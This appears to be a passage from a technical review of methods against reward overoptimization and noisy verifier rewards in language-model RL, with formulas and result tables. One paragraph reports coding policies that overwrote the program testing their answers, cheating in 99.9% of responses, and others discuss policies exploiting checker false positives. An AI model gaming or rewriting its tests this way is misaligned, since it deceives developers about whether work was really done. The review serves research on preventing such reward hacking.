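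Training and running several reward models takes more compute than using one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the extra compute by giving one network three output layers, each producing its own score. Measured against a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this network did about as well as three separate 1.3-billion-parameter reward models. It was trained on one pass through the data, compared with three for each separate model.

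Uncertainty can also be estimated from a single reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) does this, then trains the policy against a pessimistic version of the reward. Its estimate for a 7-billion-parameter reward model tracked the gap between proxy and gold rewards better than the estimate from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models.

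All these methods depend on errors showing up as uncertainty. Ensemble members usually learn from the same comparisons, so if labelers favored longer answers, every member will too, and their scores will differ little. AI judges from different companies already share many of their errors, and reward models trained on the same data probably share even more. These methods can also penalize a good answer just because it is unusual, even when its original score was right.

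A 2026 method covered by Gupta and Joshi discounts responses for a specific kind of cheating rather than for general uncertainty. The researchers studied coding policies that could overwrite the program that tested their answers. Using pairs of contrasting sentences, they found a pattern in the policy's internal activations that tracked this shortcut. They then reduced the advantage of responses in which the pattern was strong. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the share of responses that cheated fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it really solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern only while the model wrote its answers left cheating at 72.3%. The method needs access to the policy's activations and a developer who already knows which shortcut to look for.

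### Correcting for known error rates

When a checker gives pass/fail rewards and makes random errors at known rates, a developer can work backward to an unbiased reward. Let FPR be the share of wrong answers that pass and FNR the share of right answers that fail. The average observed reward is FPR for a wrong answer and 1 − FNR for a right one, so

E( observed reward ) = FPR + J · (true reward), where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

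J is Youden's index again. Solving for the true reward gives the correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.2, J is 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. The corrected reward is (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4 for a pass and (0 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.6 for a fail. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1. For a wrong answer, which passes 30% of the time, the average is 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.

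The correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero, because the gap between a corrected pass and a corrected fail is 1/J. If FPR is 0.4 and FNR is 0.5, J is 0.1, so a pass becomes 6 and a fail becomes −4. Rewards for right answers still average 1, but they have a standard deviation of 5. Small errors in the estimated rates also matter more. If a developer overestimates both rates by 0.06, the estimated J is −0.02, and the correction reverses the sign of every reward.

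Measuring the rates accurately enough also gets harder as J shrinks. El Mansouri and colleagues derive how many labeled examples guarantee a given accuracy. Under their formula, estimating J to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence requires about 880 right answers and 880 wrong ones if J is 0.5, and about 22,000 of each if J is 0.1.

In GRPO, the correction has no effect if the algorithm applies it before group normalization, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or scaling. For example, observed rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and so do the corrected rewards of 1.4, 1.4, −0.6 and −0.6.

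Noise-corrected GRPO therefore changes the divisor as well. It takes the variance of the corrected rewards, subtracts the amount expected from the checker's errors, and divides by the square root of the remainder. In the example with J at 0.5 and a policy that is right half the time, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.99, of which errors account for 0.74. The remaining 0.25 is the variance a perfect checker would produce.

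In small groups, this estimate can go wrong. In the same example, if seven of eight responses pass, the observed variance is smaller than the expected noise, and the estimate is about −0.11. The method replaces negative values with a small positive number, which then determines the size of the update.

### What the correction adds

El Mansouri and colleagues added the correction to their GSM8K runs with known flip rates. The runs used Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation. The table gives the percent accuracy with the correction and, in brackets, the gain over training without it.

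| J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 71.8 (+0.7) | 70.6 (+10.4) |
| 0.7 | 71.2 (+1.8) | 71.0 (+11.2) |
| 0.5 | 70.6 (+4.7) | 68.5 (+15.5) |
| 0.3 | 68.3 (+6.1) | 54.7 (+4.5) |
| 0.1 | 56.3 (+8.0) | 38.5 (+3.6) |
| 1.0, no correction needed | 74.3 | 65.7 |

For Llama, three of the corrected runs beat the run with perfect rewards. A correction can't recover more information than a perfect checker provides, so something else must have helped. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization.

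A simpler explanation follows from the formula. The researchers used one pair of error rates for all prompts. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes the FPR term, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, much as multiplying β by J would. The change helps because random errors otherwise leave the policy too close to the starting model. But retuning β and the learning rate might achieve much the same thing without estimating the error rates.

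With real reward models, the researchers estimated the error rates from a fifth of the training problems. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

One comparison suggests that chance affected these results. As explained above, correcting the rewards without changing the divisor should make no difference with standard GRPO. It made almost none with artificial noise, but with one of the real reward models, accuracy dropped from 76.5% to 72.8%. This drop is larger than several of the reported gains, so if it came from chance, those gains could have too.

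### A correction that needs only one error rate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call the formula above a backward correction and propose a forward correction that avoids dividing by J. It uses fixed weights in place of advantages:

- accepted response: FNR
- rejected response: FNR − 1

With an FNR of 0.2, accepted answers get a weight of +0.2 and rejected answers get −0.8. If the FPR is 0.3, a right answer averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 and a wrong answer averages 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5, or −J, so the policy learns by making wrong answers less likely. The weights never exceed 1 in size, even when J is small, but the useful signal still shrinks with J.

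Estimating FNR requires rechecking rejected answers. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400. A small language model rechecks 40 of the rejected answers and marks 10 as correct. That implies about 100 wrong rejections among the 400, so FNR is roughly 100/(600 + 100), or 14%. The estimate assumes that every accepted answer was correct and that the small model makes no mistakes.

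Cai and colleagues tested this with a real rule-based checker and used a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the second opinions. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six math benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Rule-based reward | Rule plus second opinions | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
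| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the rule-based reward. Changing a rejection to a pass whenever the second opinion overturned it lowered accuracy for three of the four policies. The small model probably approved some wrong answers. An unreliable second opinion may therefore be more useful for estimating an error rate than for changing individual rewards.

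The correction still worked when the estimated FNR was moderately wrong. The backward correction did well when the estimated rates were too low but worse when they were too high, as we would expect from dividing by J. Even the highest estimates in this test implied a J of at least 0.5, so the test didn't cover the smaller values of J where the backward correction is most fragile.

A harder test used a checker whose errors depended on the answer's format. The checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% in risky formats, such as answers without the expected box. It also accepted 20% of wrong answers. Training without correction lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, respectively.

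The size of that gain is puzzling, because neither correction changes the direction of the average update when errors are random. The forward weight is the checker's output (1 or 0) minus a constant, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the reward. However, both corrections bypass group normalization. With normal GRPO, if all eight answers in a group are right and the checker wrongly rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. Under the forward correction with an FNR of 0.2, its weight is −0.8. A run with the noisy reward and no group normalization would show how much of the gain depends on knowing the error rates.

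### Where corrections fail

An average error rate can hide prompts on which the checker is worse than chance. Suppose the answer key is right on 80% of prompts, but on the other 20% it lists a mistake the model often makes. If that mistake is the only wrong answer the model gives on those prompts, J is 1 on the first group and −1 on the second, for an average of 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 strengthens the push toward the listed mistakes as much as the push toward right answers.

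This happened in Zhu and Kang's experiments, which used answer keys built from the model's own errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed there even when given the true noise rates. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

Neither correction has been tested on false positives that a policy can exploit, and the formulas suggest that both would do badly. Once a policy learns to trigger wrong acceptances, the real FPR rises and earlier estimates of it become outdated. Multiplying the advantages by 1/J would then only speed up the exploitation.

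### Routing the reward through a value loss

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, propose a method in which part of the policy update doesn't use the reward directly. For each token in a response, it calculates

A_t = β · log( π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ) − β · KL_t

KL_t is the divergence between the policy and the starting model at that position. A_t is positive if training has raised the token's probability by more than is typical for the policy's tokens at that point. VIMPO then combines two losses:

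- The value loss is ½ · ( sum of A_t over the response − (R − average R of the group) )². It pushes the sum toward the response's reward R relative to the rest of its group.
- The actor loss is PPO's clipped loss, with a normalized A_t as each token's advantage.

A wrong reward enters the update only through the value loss. The actor loss reinforces changes that the policy has built up over many earlier batches, so random errors have had time to cancel out. The actor loss also gives each token its own advantage, which GRPO does not.

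In practice the separation is incomplete. Kang and colleagues used a β of 0.0005, so a response that has become e⁵⁰ times likelier than under the starting model adds only 0.025 to the sum, against a typical target of 0.5. Because the sum is so far below its target, the value loss acts much like an ordinary policy gradient, adjusting each response's probability in proportion to its noisy reward. But it doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so if one of eight right answers is wrongly rejected, that answer counts for −0.875 instead of −2.65.

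The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems with 25% of the rewards flipped independently, which gives a J of 0.5. After 200 steps, accuracy in percent was as follows.

| Benchmark | GRPO | VIMPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 18.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.7 | 14.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.9 | 32.3 |
| Average | 32.2 | 35.9 |

VIMPO also beat GRPO without noise, by 39.5% to 37.4% after full training. Since it learned faster in general, its lead at step 200 may partly reflect speed rather than resistance to noise. Each result comes from one run. The method also needs both models' complete probability distributions at every token, which takes a lot of computing resources for large models and long answers.

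Feeding earlier changes back into the update could make systematic errors worse. If the value loss has trained the policy to write overrated phrases, the actor loss will reinforce them too. Kang and colleagues tested only random flips, not systematic errors.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The oldest remedies limit the damage bad scores can do without identifying which scores are bad. Zheng and colleagues compared several of them in 2023, using PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. Without such limits, the policy collapsed into a few patterns that scored well.

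Reward scaling, which divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, made little difference. This is unsurprising because dividing all rewards by the same number doesn't change which responses score above average. It does change the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty. Halving the rewards has the same effect on the objective's optimum as doubling β.

Normalizing and clipping the rewards worked better for a while. The formula is

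r_clipped = clip( (r − mean) / std, −δ, δ )

With δ at 0.3, a response that scores five standard deviations above the mean counts no more than one that scores 0.3 above. This removes the extra reward for extreme scores, including the rare, very large errors that can overwhelm a KL penalty. But it also discards most differences between responses. If scores follow a bell curve, about 76% of them end up at one of the two limits. An overrated response's score also stays positive, so the policy keeps learning from the error. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, training was stable at first, but KL divergence and other warning signs kept rising, which suggested that training would collapse later.

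A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 was one of the few changes that kept training stable for long. A bonus for varied output also did, but it was harder to tune. Anthropic had earlier used a much weaker penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and found no significant effect. Zheng and colleagues then combined reward normalization, clipping and the KL penalty with several other changes, including training the critic before PPO began. This version ran stably for 10,000 steps. On English prompts designed to test harmlessness, people preferred its answers 62% of the time, preferred the supervised model's 5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

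These results don't quite contradict the 2022 overoptimization experiments, in which a KL penalty gave no better true reward at a given distance from the starting model. A penalty can keep a policy in the region where the reward model is accurate without improving the reward model there. PPO's clipping is also no substitute for more accurate rewards, since El Mansouri and colleagues found that their correction still helped with clipping switched on.

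Early stopping is the easiest limit to apply. A developer saves copies of the policy during training and keeps the one from before the true reward started to fall. That point is hard to find because the proxy reward keeps rising past it. A fixed number of steps doesn't transfer well between models. In Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiments, the larger policy peaked much sooner than the smaller one. The developer therefore needs regular checks by people, or by a judge that wasn't used in training.

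Many experiments include a form of early stopping that would be unavailable in RLHF. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reported each method's best score on each benchmark over five epochs. These scores measure how good each policy became, but not whether filtering would have prevented a later decline. If errors are purely random, stopping early also means the policy misses improvement it would have made with more steps.

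Another option is to limit when an unreliable score counts. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses an answer checker as the main reward and a process reward model only when every response in a group has failed, because GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from that group. The method avoided the exploitation that occurred when the process reward model supplied the whole reward.

### Which errors each method has faced

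Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of their 58 studies tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The table covers the methods in this section.

| Method | Errors in the tests | Result | Failed or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PF-PPO | Reward models' own errors on code and math | 1.2 to 3.2 points better than PPO on all responses (code) | Untested on planted exploitable errors |
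| Ensemble with a penalty | Overoptimization against a gold model, 25% wrong labels | Less overoptimization with PPO, none with a small KL penalty added | Can't detect errors that all members share |
| Uncertainty from one reward model | Overoptimization against a gold model | Tracked errors better than an ensemble of similar size | Can't detect confident errors |
| Discounting a known shortcut | One exploit in coding tasks | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% | Untested on other shortcuts |
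| Backward and forward corrections | Random flips, format-dependent errors, a real checker | 1.4 to 2.4 points with a real checker (forward) | Forward version failed on keys built from the model's own errors |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | Random flips, real reward models | 0.1 to 6.7 points with real reward models | Untested on exploitable errors |
| VIMPO | 25% random flips | 3.7 points better than GRPO after 200 steps | Untested on systematic errors |
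| Reward normalization and clipping | A reward model's own errors | Delayed collapse | Leaves the sign of an error unchanged |
| KL penalty | Reward models' own errors, random flips | Long stable training in one study, no better true reward at a given KL in another | Rare, enormous errors can defeat it; lowers final accuracy under random errors |
| Early stopping | Overoptimization curves, judged afterward | Would keep the policy near its peak | Needs a trustworthy measure of true reward |
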